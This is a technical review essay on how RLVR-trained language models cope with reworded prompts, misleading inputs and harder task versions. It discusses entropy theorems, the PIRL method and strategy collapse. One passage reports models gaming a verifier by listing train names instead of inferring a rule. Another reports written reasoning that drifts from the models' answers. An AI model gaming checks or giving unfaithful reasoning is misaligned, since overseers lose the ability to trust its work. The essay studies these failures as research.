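A theorem from reinforcement learning for robots and simulated control tasks gives a reason to expect a more random policy to cope better with change. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that training with an entropy bonus also maximizes a lower bound on how well the policy does after certain changes to its task. Petrenko and colleagues cite the theorem at the start of their study of entropy in language models. Whether it applies to such models depends on which changes the proof allows and how large the bonus is.

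### Two answers, one of which stops earning

Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, A and B, and each receives a reward of 1 in training. A policy that always answers A gets an average reward of 1, and so does a policy that gives each answer half the time. If the reward for one of the answers then drops to 0, the first policy's average reward is 0 in the worst case, and the second's is 0.5.

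Dymetman and *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) both show that training on correctness alone rewards the two policies equally. Adding an entropy bonus favours the even split.

### The guarantee and its proof

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning maximizes

J = E[ Σ (r + α × H) ],

where the sum runs over the steps of an episode, r is the reward at a step, H is the entropy of the policy's choice there, and α is the weight of the bonus. To define robustness, imagine an opponent who sees the policy and then changes the rewards to hurt it. For a single choice, let d(a) be the amount by which the opponent cuts the reward for answer a. The cuts must satisfy

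α log Σ exp(d(a)/α) ≤ c,

where c is the opponent's budget. The worst the opponent can do is then

worst-case reward = average training reward + α × H − c.

In the main step of the proof, with α = 1, the opponent chooses d(a) to maximize the expected loss, Σ π(a)d(a). The loss is largest when exp(d(a)) is proportional to π(a), which means cutting the reward most for the answers the policy gives most often. Using the whole budget this way gives d(a) = log π(a) + c. The expected loss is then c − H, where H is the policy's entropy, so a policy that spreads its answers more loses less. Eysenbach and Levine extend this to longer episodes by averaging over the states that the policy visits. They assume that rewards are finite and that the policy gives every action nonzero probability.

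In the example, the opponent cuts one reward by 1 and the other by 0, which takes a budget of log(e + 1) ≈ 1.31. The even split has an entropy of 0.69, so its guaranteed reward is 1 + 0.69 − 1.31 = 0.38. Always answering A has zero entropy, so its guaranteed reward is 1 + 0 − 1.31 = −0.31. Both guarantees are below the true worst cases of 0.5 and 0 because the same budget also allows other changes, such as cutting both rewards by 0.62.

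The version with an explicit budget and weight follows *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025). Eysenbach and Levine equate the worst case with J itself, which corresponds to a budget of zero. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) points out that the opponent can then only raise rewards, so the guarantee doesn't cover the loss of an answer. It replaces the entropy bonus with a KL penalty towards a reference policy, which lets the opponent cut some rewards, but only by raising others.

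### Obstacles and changed dynamics

The second theorem covers changes to the dynamics, the rule that determines which state follows an action. In one of Eysenbach and Levine's experiments, a simulated robot arm learned to push a puck to a goal. The maximum-entropy policy used many routes, and some still worked after the researchers added an obstacle. The policy from standard training used one route and almost always hit the obstacle.

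In another task, the arm had to insert a peg into a hole. Both kinds of policy nearly always succeeded when the hole moved slightly. Only the maximum-entropy policy still succeeded after a shift of 1.5 or 2 centimetres, and neither handled larger shifts.

The proof turns a change in dynamics into a change in reward. The return under the new dynamics equals a weighted average over episodes from the original dynamics, where each weight is how much more or less likely the episode has become. Taking logarithms turns these weights into terms added to the reward, so the first argument applies. The policy must therefore train on the logarithm of the reward, plus a term for the randomness of the dynamics.

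As printed, the final inequality also leaves out the opponent's budget. For a single step with a constant reward of 1 and two equally likely actions, it gives a lower bound of 2 on a quantity that equals 1.69. Ashlag and colleagues subtract the budget in their version for a related bonus.

They also prove that no bonus based only on the policy and the original dynamics can exactly match the worst case under new dynamics. If every state gives the same reward, changing the dynamics doesn't reduce the total reward, but the bonus still differs between policies. An entropy bonus can therefore give at best a lower bound on the worst case.

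### A reworded prompt is a new starting state

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and appending a given token always leads to the same next state. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) note in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that most RLVR environments are deterministic in this way. The dynamics could change in agent tasks, where a program responds to the model's commands, but not in an ordinary mathematics problem.

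Rewording a prompt changes the starting state. In Eysenbach and Levine's theorem, the opponent can change rewards and transitions but not the distribution of starting states, so the theorem doesn't cover reworded prompts.

Treating the choice of prompt as a first transition doesn't solve this. If the old wordings disappear, the theorem's measure of change becomes infinite. If new wordings are added to the old ones, the measure can stay finite. But the bound then depends only on rewards from the old prompts, so it would hold even if the policy failed on every new one.

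A more basic problem is that the entropy bonus acts only on states the policy visits in training. On new prompts, the policy's behaviour depends on how the network generalizes, and training alone can't single out a policy that ignores wording. High entropy on the training prompts doesn't guarantee high entropy or accuracy on new ones.

Harder problems and new tasks also bring new starting states. The theorem fits better when the prompt stays the same and the verifier becomes stricter, for instance because new unit tests reject a program that used to pass. A policy that also writes a second kind of program may still succeed. In a small artificial experiment close to this case, He and colleagues kept the same options but raised the passing score, and preserving rare options helped.

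The dynamics theorem also requires strictly positive rewards, but a pass-or-fail reward is 0 when a rollout fails. The bound uses the logarithm of the reward, which is minus infinity at 0, so if any rollout can fail, the bound guarantees only that the return is at least 0.

### Small bonuses and large vocabularies

The table gives the guaranteed reward in the two-answer example for different weights. The last column assumes that A and B are single tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000 and that all other tokens are wrong.

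| Weight α | Always A | Even split, two options | Even split, 100,000 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −6.4 | 0.49 | −107 |
| 1 | −0.31 | 0.38 | −9.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.07 | −0.10 |
| 0.001 | 0.00 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 |
| True worst case | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With two options, a large weight gives the even split a guarantee close to its true worst case. With 100,000 options, even the best weight (around 0.07) guarantees a reward of only about 0.04. Negative guarantees are useless because the reward can't fall below 0.

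Eysenbach and Levine stress that robustness requires a relatively large weight on the entropy bonus. When they moved the puck partway through an episode, only the policy trained with the largest weight coped with the larger disturbances. In RLVR, entropy bonuses are usually small or absent. With no bonus, the formula subtracts the same budget from every policy's training reward, so it gives no reason to prefer a random one.

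A policy can do well even when its guarantee is weak. If A and B earn exactly the same reward, even a tiny bonus makes the even split optimal, with a true worst case of 0.5. But the optimal probabilities are proportional to exp(r/α), so a tiny bonus keeps the split near even only when the rewards are almost identical. If one route passes 99% of the time and another 98%, the optimal policy with a bonus weight of 0.1 uses them 52.5% and 47.5% of the time. With a weight of 0.001, it uses the first about 22,000 times as often as the second.

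The KL penalty has the same limitation. In Brekelmans and colleagues' analysis, the worst-case cut to a response's reward is α log(π/π₀), where α is the penalty's weight, and π and π₀ are the response's probabilities under the trained and reference policies. If α is 0.001 and training raises a route's probability from 30% to 90%, the cut is about 0.001, whereas a route that stops working loses a full point.

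### Randomness in the wrong place

The formula counts all entropy equally, even when it comes from putting probability on wrong answers. If the example also includes a wrong answer C, a policy split evenly between A and B has the same entropy, 0.69, as one split evenly between A and C. The first policy gets a reward of 1 in training and 0.5 in the worst case, while the second gets 0.5 in training and 0 if A is no longer rewarded.

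A large bonus can also push most of the probability onto wrong answers. If two of 100 possible answers are right and the weight is 1, the policy that maximizes J is right only 5.3% of the time. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) found a similar trade-off in a simulated pendulum task with different rewards for training and testing. Some entropy improved performance on the test reward, but a weight of 1 reduced it.

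Ashlag and colleagues argue that an entropy bonus on actions typically scatters behaviour around a single route, even among successful responses. They also tested a bonus for state entropy, which rewards the policy for spreading its visits over more states. Among policies trained in an empty grid, those with the state bonus did best when a large wall blocked part of the way. Those with the action bonus alone did slightly better when small obstacles were scattered across the grid.

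State entropy doesn't carry over directly to text. In a grid, different paths can lead to the same square, but two different texts are always different states. The entropy of the text so far is the sum of the expected entropies of its token choices, so a policy can raise it by varying its wording. A useful version would need to group texts by approach, which RepExp attempts to do with hidden states.

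### A guarantee built for RLVR

Zhu and colleagues instead use PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit how far a model's accuracy on new examples can fall below its accuracy in training. The idea is that if a few thousand bits can describe everything training changed in the model, it can't have memorized hundreds of thousands of answers.

The researchers first trained Qwen3.5-4B with ordinary RLVR, then trained a second copy of the base model to imitate the result by adjusting only 3,984 numbers, each rounded to one of five values. For mathematics, these changes could be described in about 7,700 bits, while the training set contained 456,285 problems. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the base model's accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the compressed copy's.

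This guarantee covers only new prompts from the training distribution. For a shifted distribution, Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) × √( log(2/δ) / (2m) ),

where the measured accuracy comes from m prompts drawn independently from the new distribution, with n responses to each. At 95% confidence and with 64 responses per prompt, the margin is 2.4 points for 4,096 prompts and 15 points for 100. The verifier must work on the new prompts, and the researchers must choose the policy without using them.

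The number of bits no longer appears in this formula. The bound is essentially the usual margin of error for a test set, and it applies equally to policies trained with and without exploration. It needs labelled examples because we can't tell from results on the training prompts whether a policy depends on their particular wording.

Zhu and colleagues also tested each compressed model on the three domains it had not trained on. In nine of the twelve combinations, the guaranteed accuracy was higher than the base model's measured accuracy. Training on mathematics transferred best, and its guaranteed accuracy on general knowledge was 25.9 points above the base model's accuracy. These tests didn't compare exploration methods, so they aren't evidence for or against the robustness hypothesis.

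### What to expect on shifted prompts and tasks

The theorem concerns the worst case, while most experiments on language models report average accuracy. In the two-answer example, if a coin toss decides which answer stops receiving reward, both policies get an average reward of 0.5. Spreading probability should therefore raise pass@1 after a shift only if the shift tends to make the approaches that training favoured fail.

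The difference should be easier to see with repeated attempts. Given eight tries, the policy that splits evenly succeeds 99.6% of the time after the coin toss, while the policy that always answers A succeeds only half the time. An experiment that reports only pass@1 could miss this benefit of diversity.

Neither guarantee predicts that exploration will help with reworded prompts. Exploration has a better chance of helping with harder versions of a trained task, because a solution method it preserved is more likely to work there than on a different task.

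## Reworded prompts: accuracy gains that depend on the template

A prompt template is the fixed text around a question, such as an instruction to reason step by step and put the answer in a box. RLVR usually keeps one template throughout training. In *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether the accuracy gains survive a change of template in two vision-language models, which take an image along with the text. For one of the models, the average gain disappeared when the template changed.

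### The template-stress test

Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B with GRPO, with separate runs for school exam questions, medical images and documents. They tested the policies on seven benchmarks, using either the training template or one drawn from up to 15 templates with the same meaning. They also ran GRPO with five training templates, and compared both GRPO versions with their own method, Prompt-Invariant RLVR (PIRL).

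The table shows percent accuracy averaged over the seven benchmarks, first under the training template and then under the new ones. The changes are calculated from the unrounded averages.

| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Change | Qwen3-VL-8B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 49.9 → 49.9 | 0.0 | 55.4 → 55.8 | +0.3 |
| GRPO, one template | 52.2 → 49.2 | −2.9 | 57.5 → 56.3 | −1.3 |
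| GRPO, five templates | 51.5 → 50.4 | −1.1 | 57.0 → 56.1 | −0.9 |
| PIRL | 52.8 → 52.7 | −0.1 | 58.4 → 57.8 | −0.5 |

With one template, GRPO raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average accuracy by 2.3 points, but under new templates the trained model was slightly worse than the base model. The base model's average didn't change under the new templates, so the training made the model sensitive to the template.

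The largest drop was on PathVQA, a set of 6,761 questions about pathology images. GRPO raised accuracy from 43.0% to 48.1% under the training template. Under new templates, the trained model fell to 41.4%, below the base model's 42.4%. Training with five templates gave 45.8% and 43.2% under the training and new templates, respectively, and PIRL gave 49.3% and 48.5%.

The effect on Qwen3-VL-8B was milder. The model kept about a quarter of its average gain, and only two of its seven drops exceeded 1.5 points, the size below which Tang and colleagues treat a difference as inconclusive. Five templates were no better than one for this model when judged by accuracy under new templates rather than by the size of the drop.

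Some of the published figures look odd because they are identical for two different models. On the three medical benchmarks, the changes after training with five templates are −1.3, −2.6 and −1.3 points for both Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. With PIRL, they are +0.8, −0.8 and −2.7 for both. The models are very unlikely to agree to a tenth of a point six times by chance. The margins of error are also identical for every method on a given benchmark, so they can't be the measured spread of separate runs. The changes after plain GRPO do differ between the models, so I put more weight on the finding that GRPO adds sensitivity than on the ranking of the remedies.

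### Right answers in the wrong format

One explanation is that the verifier normally awards 1 only if the response has the right answer in the required format, and 0 otherwise. A right answer outside the box therefore gets the same reward as a wrong answer inside it.

Suppose that two of eight rollouts put the right answer in the box, three put the right answer outside it, and three put a wrong answer in it. GRPO gives the first two an advantage of +1.73 and the other six −0.58. The update therefore makes the three correct solutions with unboxed answers less likely, along with their formatting mistake.

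Tang and colleagues calculate how much of the reward's variation reflects correctness among well-formatted responses. If a share f of responses follow the format, a share c have the right answer, and the two are independent, this fraction is

(1 − c) / (1 − fc).

With c = 0.5, it is 56% when 20% of the responses follow the format and 95% when 95% do. The problem therefore fades as the policy learns the format. It may slow early training, but it doesn't by itself explain why a policy that has learned one format would fail when the prompt asks for another.

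### Two policies that training can't tell apart

The other explanation is that the training objective depends only on the templates used in training. Tang and colleagues prove that two policies can get the same training reward and still differ on a new template. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Every training template asks for the answer in a box. A new template asks for it between answer tags, and its verifier accepts nothing else.
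2. Two policies behave identically on every template except the new one. On the training templates, both always give the right answer in a box.
3. On the new template, one policy still uses a box and the other uses the tags. Both give the right answer.
4. Training never uses the new template, so both policies get the maximum training reward.
5. If a share m of the prompts in later use follow the new template, the policies' average rewards differ by m × (maximum reward − minimum reward). With rewards of 0 and 1 and m = 0.3, the difference is 0.3.

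This is called a non-identifiability argument because the training reward isn't enough to determine which of the two policies is better. More training on the same templates doesn't help, and neither does an entropy bonus, because both policies would receive the same bonus. The maximum-entropy theorem doesn't show which policy is better either.

The argument proves only that the bad policy exists, and Tang and colleagues say that it doesn't predict which policy training will produce. It also applies to any training on a limited set of prompts, including imitation of written solutions. A base model has usually been trained on many kinds of instruction, which may be why it handles new templates well. Further training on a single template doesn't reward the model for keeping that ability, though the model won't necessarily lose it.

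In the proof, the worse policy gives the correct answer but in the wrong format. A broader version allows policies that give wrong answers outside the training prompts. The accuracy figures don't distinguish between these two failures in the experiments. If the trained models mostly wrote correct answers in the old format, a more tolerant answer checker would recover much of the lost accuracy, and the brittleness would come more from failing to follow instructions than from faulty reasoning.

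### Training on disturbed prompts

PIRL starts from the five training templates and makes three further changes. It replaces the binary reward with a three-valued one: +1 for a right answer in the requested format, 0 for a wrong answer in that format, and −1 if the verifier finds no answer where the prompt asked for one. It also adds a term, with a weight of 0.01, from a separate model that scores the meaning of the response regardless of its format.

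In the earlier example, ignoring the extra term, the two fully correct rollouts would get an advantage of +1.44, and the three wrong answers in a box would get +0.16. The three right answers outside the box would get −1.12, about twice the penalty they got before. So the new reward separates bad formatting from wrong answers, but mainly by punishing bad formatting harder. The score for meaning can offset some of that penalty, because PIRL standardizes the two parts of the reward separately before combining them.

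PIRL also disturbs the instruction in each prompt by adding a small vector to the embeddings of the instruction's tokens. It adjusts the vector in four steps to lower the policy's reward, keeping the vector's length within 10% of the typical length of an instruction embedding. The image, the question and the correct answer stay the same. PIRL then trains the policy on the disturbed prompt, whereas EDEN updates the policy as if responses to a noisy input were responses to the original one. The four adjustment steps make training about 25% slower.

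The last change adds a consistency term, a KL penalty on the difference between the policy's next-token probabilities under the disturbed and undisturbed prompts. It pushes the policy to continue a response the same way under both.

Tang and colleagues removed parts of the method in tests on the exam questions with Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Training | Mean change under new templates (points) |
|---|---|
| GRPO, one template | −2.3 |
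| New reward and disturbed prompts, one template | −0.9 |
| New reward, five templates | 0.0 |
| Full PIRL | +0.6 |

The PIRL paper concedes that these results don't show that either the new reward or the disturbed prompts are needed in addition to the five templates. The main results don't show it either. On the same three benchmarks, ordinary GRPO with five templates had a mean change of −0.6, 1.2 points from full PIRL and within the range the paper calls inconclusive. Someone who wants most of the benefit could train with several templates.

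Other changes to the input did more damage. A second test rephrased questions, added irrelevant sentences, switched between multiple-choice and open questions, and altered images. On VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, these changes raised the base Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 64.7% to 66.1%, but lowered the GRPO-trained model's from 73.5% to 61.4% and the PIRL-trained model's from 72.6% to 65.3%, leaving both below the base model. Some of the changes make a question harder or even alter its answer, so this isn't a clean test of rewording, but the same changes slightly raised the base model's accuracy on this benchmark.

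### Misleading captions and reasoning

A prompt can also contain false information. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, a study from Apple, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models images with misleading captions, such as one that misstates which side of an object faces the camera. In another condition, they started the model's response with false reasoning. Both changes substantially lowered the accuracy of five public models trained with reinforcement learning from Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

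A language model checked whether the conclusion of each tested model's written reasoning matched its final answer, and two other judges agreed with the checker on 89% to 94% of examples. The models that best withstood the misleading text were also the most inconsistent. They often followed the false reasoning in writing and then gave the correct answer.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on about 47,000 questions about counting and spatial relations. Some runs also included 2,100 geometry problems. During training, accuracy rose on both ordinary and misleading prompts, and the entropy of the answer fell steadily. But the reasoning, which the verifier didn't check, became less consistent with the answer, even on ordinary prompts.

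In a further run, 40% of the spatial and counting prompts included an added caption or the start of a line of reasoning. Half of these additions were correct and half were false, so the policy couldn't succeed by always distrusting them. With misleading captions, this policy came close to its ordinary accuracy. It improved less when the false text was in its own response, and its reasoning still became less consistent with its answers.

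Rewarding only correct answers with consistent reasoning kept accuracy and consistency from diverging. But when this reward was combined with the added text, training collapsed onto a shortcut, and the policy followed the helpful captions and reasoning instead of learning to judge them. Zhao and colleagues warn that differences between random seeds were sometimes larger than those between training sets, so the finer comparisons are uncertain.

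These results make accuracy harder to use as a measure of robustness. A policy can still answer correctly after false reasoning if its answers don't depend on what it has written, but its explanations are then less useful to anyone checking them.

Zhao and colleagues also tested how well the five public models' certainty on the ordinary prompt predicted whether they would still be right after a misleading caption. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, low entropy over the answer options scored between 0.49 and 0.71, and the probability of the correct option scored between 0.64 and 0.73. If anything, the answers that survived were the more certain ones. However, the study measured entropy over answer options, not over ways of reaching the answer.

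### The evidence from text-only models

Concern about templates predates the current wave of RLVR. *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (2024) trained text-only models of at most 1.3 billion parameters to act in simple text games. Training made them more sensitive to how the prompt presented the same situation.

Models trained without RLVR can also be sensitive to wording. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) tested two 7B instruction-following models on reworded versions of about 600 school science questions, and accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points. A language model wrote the rewordings and sometimes changed the meaning, which may explain part of the drop.

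*Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (Chen, Chen and Lu, 2026) is a text-only study that gave models the same test before and after RLVR. It trained them to calculate causal effects from stated probabilities, using questions built from fixed templates, and used DeepSeek-R1 to reword the test questions. The table gives percent accuracy on the original questions, followed by the reworded ones. Imitation here means supervised training on written solutions.

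| Model | Before training | Imitation | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 15.1 → 16.3 | 41.1 → 37.4 | 51.1 → 47.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 21.3 → 25.6 | 56.0 → 49.0 | 86.1 → 81.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 15.4 → 23.4 | 49.3 → 39.0 | 58.5 → 50.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 29.6 → 35.9 | 72.7 → 70.5 | 91.6 → 83.5 |

Every model scored higher on the reworded questions than on the originals before training and lower afterwards, so training did make the models depend on the wording. But the average drop was similar with GRPO (6.2 points) and imitation (5.8), which suggests that the cause is practice on a narrow set of templates rather than reinforcement learning in particular. GRPO also kept most of its gain, with an average advantage over the untrained models of 51 points on the original questions and 40 on the reworded ones, whereas Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost its entire gain of about two points.

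Another text-only test suggests the opposite. In *PerMix-RLVR*, Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on school word problems, then tested it with 16 personas in the prompt, from scientific experts to a kindergartener. On MATH500, the gap between the best and worst persona was 17.4 points before training and 15.6 after. On easy programming problems, it widened from 7.9 to 8.5 points. Both changes are small, and each gap compares only two of the 16 personas. The standard deviation across personas on MATH500 was 3.8 points before and after training.

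Varying the persona during training had a clearer effect. It narrowed the MATH500 gap to 7.6 points, mostly by raising accuracy with the worst persona from 34.0% to 41.0%, even though none of the test personas appeared in training. It also improved role-playing, which plain GRPO had made slightly worse. However, changing the persona isn't quite the same as rewording the prompt, since an instruction to act like a kindergartener can reasonably lead a model to get the mathematics wrong.

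These studies change the wording of questions or the persona, but none repeats the template-stress test. They support the narrower claim that training on one set of wordings can make a model depend on those wordings. The degree of dependence varies a lot between tasks.

### Varying the prompt or varying the responses

Exploration methods make the policy try different responses to the same prompt, while PIRL and training with several templates change the prompt. A policy that explores might solve the nested-root equation by both substitution and factoring, but if every training prompt requires the answer in a box, it gets no practice at putting the answer anywhere else. A policy trained with many templates might put its answer wherever the prompt specifies but still use only substitution.

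Varying the prompt can also make the responses more varied. In *PrAg-PO*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small text-only models on mathematics with 13 or 35 templates. Some templates required reasoning between tags, some required a separate check of the work, and some required no particular structure. Each had its own format reward, and all rollouts in a group shared a template so that their rewards were comparable. Without the format rewards, the model did not follow the instructions and training collapsed early, as it did with a single template.

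With the format rewards, training ran much longer before collapsing. At the best checkpoint, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 45.2% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.1% when trained with DAPO. A distilled DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size averaged 58.2%, compared with 54.4% with DAPO. Lu and colleagues tested every policy with one default template, so the gains show that training on varied prompts can improve ordinary accuracy but don't show whether the policies cope better with new wording.

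PIRL may also have preserved some variety in responses. On three medical benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's pass@8 was 0.6 to 2.5 points lower after GRPO than before training, while PIRL kept it at the base model's level or slightly above. The largest difference was on a benchmark where pass@8 was almost the same as pass@1 for all three models, so that difference reflects accuracy more than variety.

Testing the reverse, that exploring more responses makes a policy less dependent on its template, would require a different experiment. Researchers would train four policies, with or without an exploration bonus and on either one template or several, then test them all on templates not used to train any of them.

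## Harder versions of a trained task: a strategy abandoned

A policy that handles any template can still fail when the problem itself gets harder. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) studied this with string functions, small programs that turn one string of digits into another. The model sees a function's code and an output, and must find several inputs that produce that output. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned through reinforcement learning to work out the inputs step by step, but on harder versions of the task it often guessed them.

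### Deriving and guessing

One of the functions replaces each digit with the absolute difference between it and the next digit, comparing the last digit with the first. For example, the model might be given the output 1322 and have to find two inputs that produce it.

Derivation uses the structure of the function. The steps between neighbouring digits have sizes 1, 3, 2 and 2, and the last step returns to the first digit. The steps must therefore go up 1 and 3 and then down 2 and 2, or down 1 and 3 and then up 2 and 2. The first pattern gives 0142 when it starts from 0 and 1253 when it starts from 1. There are 12 solutions in all.

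In brute-force enumeration, the model writes down complete strings and tests each one. Counting up from 0000, it would reach 0142 on the 143rd attempt and 1253 on the 1,254th. At ten tokens per attempt, reaching 1253 would take over 12,000 tokens, but responses in this study could have at most 8,192. Each extra digit multiplies the number of possible strings by ten but adds only one equation to a derivation.

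Pang and Wang wrote 24 functions in which different inputs can give the same output. They used 18 for training and kept six for testing. Their basic test has the same format as the training problems, with outputs of four to six digits and two inputs to find. They treat it as in-distribution even though the functions are new. Four further tests are harder:

- More answers: the model must find three to six inputs.
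- Longer outputs: the output has six to ten digits.
- Both of these changes together.
- Changed length: the input and output differ in length by one digit, which never happens in training.

The changed-length test seems to combine several difficulties. Its published example has a nine-digit output and requires three inputs. All six of its functions also use remainders after division by 5, an operation missing from the list of training functions.

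The verifier runs the function on every input the model submits. If the problem asks for k inputs and the model submits m,

score = min(distinct correct inputs, k) / max(k, m).

Finding two of three requested inputs scores 2/3. Submitting three correct inputs and one wrong one scores 3/4, so padding the list with guesses lowers the score. In training, this score made up 90% of the reward, and formatting made up the rest.

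### Fewer derivations on harder problems

A language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, labelled the strategy in every response, correct or incorrect. A response counts as derivation if it gets most digits from equations, even if it tries several values for a few digits, and as enumeration if it guesses whole strings. Gemini's labels agreed with human labels on 96 of 100 responses.

After 200 training updates, the model scored just over 90% on the basic test and used derivation in 85% of its responses. Accuracy stayed above 80% when problems asked for more answers. On the other three tests, derivation fell below 50% of responses, and on the changed-length problems accuracy was only 6%. Most failures were responses that kept trying digits until they hit the token limit. Pang and Wang call this reasoning-strategy collapse. (Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, use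 a similar term for the loss of strategies during training, a different problem.)

The labels may overstate the switch. The judge had a third label for responses stuck in repetition, which the study merged with enumeration. The judge was told to use that label even when a response began with a valid derivation but then spent most of its length repeating itself.

The tests also used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token and encourages such loops. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 1.5B reasoning model with greedy decoding looped in 51% of its responses to hard AIME problems and 13% of its responses to easier ones. Some derivations may therefore be missing because the model got stuck in a loop. Counting loops separately and repeating the tests at a higher temperature would show how many.

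### Was the model too weak, or gaming the verifier?

Pang and Wang argue that the base model isn't too weak for the task, because it reaches about 90% on the basic test after training. That result alone shows only that the model can learn to invert functions on short strings. A second policy, trained from the same base model on a different mix of problems, is better evidence, because it used derivation in 92% of its responses to the changed-length problems.

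The published changed-length example is also easy for anyone who reads the code. The function adds the first and last input digits to get the first output digit, takes the other output digits from the middle of the input, and reduces each to its remainder after division by 5. For the output 424331344, adding a 0 at the end gives a correct input, 4243313440. Adding 5 to any of the middle digits gives another correct input. A random ten-digit guess would succeed about once in two million tries.

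The model's weakness still plays some part, since even the second policy scored only 25% on these problems. Pang and Wang rejected Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as too weak, because it reached only 27.1% on the basic test after training, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct as too strong, because it reached 97.8% within 20 updates. Choosing a model this way is reasonable for isolating the effect, but a result from one such model doesn't show how common the effect is.

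The case against reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the intended task, is stronger. The verifier checks every input by running the function and ignores duplicates, so even an input found by guessing is a real solution. But in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* by Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), models had to infer a rule, such as "trains carrying a red car go east", and some models trained with RLVR instead listed the eastbound trains by name. A verifier that checked only those trains accepted the list, but the list failed once the researchers renamed the trains.

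The string task has no such loophole. But its verifier rewards enumeration whenever it works, and about 15% of responses on the basic test used it. Training probably reinforced both strategies to some extent.

In other tasks, a policy can earn high rewards even though its strategy is poor from the start. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) trained the same Qwen model to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. The reward depended only on that length, and the policy soon stopped writing out its reasoning. On lists of unfamiliar lengths, its most common answer was right more often than the base model's, but it rarely identified the correct subsequence. The policy in the string task had learned a sound strategy, so its failure on harder versions was more difficult to predict from its training results.

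Harder versions of a task don't always cause such a failure. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to apply two string functions in succession. Its accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on problems with three functions and from 1% to 15% on problems with four. That task has one natural strategy, applying the functions in order, so the model has less opportunity to switch to a worse one.

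### Mixing in problems with a single answer

To fix this, Pang and Wang took half of the training problems from functions with exactly one input for each output. One such function reverses the string and adds 1 to every digit. To invert 4321, the model subtracts 1 from each digit and reverses the result, which gives 0123. A random guess would be right once in 10,000 tries.

The original policy is called Mono and the new one Mixed. Both scored 91% to 92% on the basic test. The table shows percentages on the changed-length problems for the main run and two repeats with new random seeds and training data.

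| Run | Mono accuracy | Mixed accuracy | Mono derivation | Mixed derivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6.0 | 25.2 | 48.0 | 91.6 |
| Repeat 1 | 5.7 | 21.6 | 46.0 | 95.1 |
| Repeat 2 | 4.1 | 18.3 | 50.8 | 93.2 |

The effect is large and consistent, but the change of strategy explains only part of the gain in accuracy. In the main run, Mono used derivation 48% of the time and scored 6%, so its derivations scored at most 12.5% on average. At that rate, using derivation 91.6% of the time would give about 11.5% accuracy. Mixed scored 25.2%, so most of the improvement seems to come from carrying out derivations better. This calculation assumes that the problems on which Mono guessed were no easier to derive than the others.

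Several controls rule out simpler explanations:

- Adding more functions with several inputs per output, so that Mono trained on as many functions as Mixed, did not help. The variety of functions therefore doesn't explain the gain.
- Repeating the comparison with a new set of functions gave the same pattern.
- Mixed earned less reward than Mono early in training but slightly more by the end, so its training problems weren't consistently harder.

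Derivation became more common as the share of single-answer problems rose from a quarter to three quarters, but accuracy was highest when the share was half. In an audit of 128 problems on which the policies disagreed, execution errors affected 32.8% of responses at the three-quarters share and 24.2% at half.

One of those errors involved a function that keeps a running total of the input digits and, after each digit, outputs the last digit of the total's square. For the output 119641, the policy set up the right equations, solved the first few, wrote that it would solve the rest similarly, and answered 102864. The first three digits are fine, but the full answer is wrong. One correct input is 102189.

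Training on somewhat harder problems may be another remedy. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) first trained small models on arithmetic problems with two to ten operations. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations then improved pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20. They conclude that such gains require training problems that are neither already easy nor far beyond the model's ability.

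### Credit for narrowing the search

Pang and Wang explain their remedy by how much information each step provides. Finding one of the 12 correct inputs for 1322 among 10,000 strings takes log₂(10,000/12), or about 9.7 bits. Working out one digit can provide up to 3.3 bits, while rejecting one wrong string provides about 0.0001 bits. Longer strings require more bits, so a model that tries strings one by one runs out of tokens long before a model that derives the digits.

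A verifier that checks only the final answer can still favour informative steps. Let p be the chance that the policy will eventually succeed, given the text so far. The expected credit for the next token is

Δp = p(after the token) − p(before the token).

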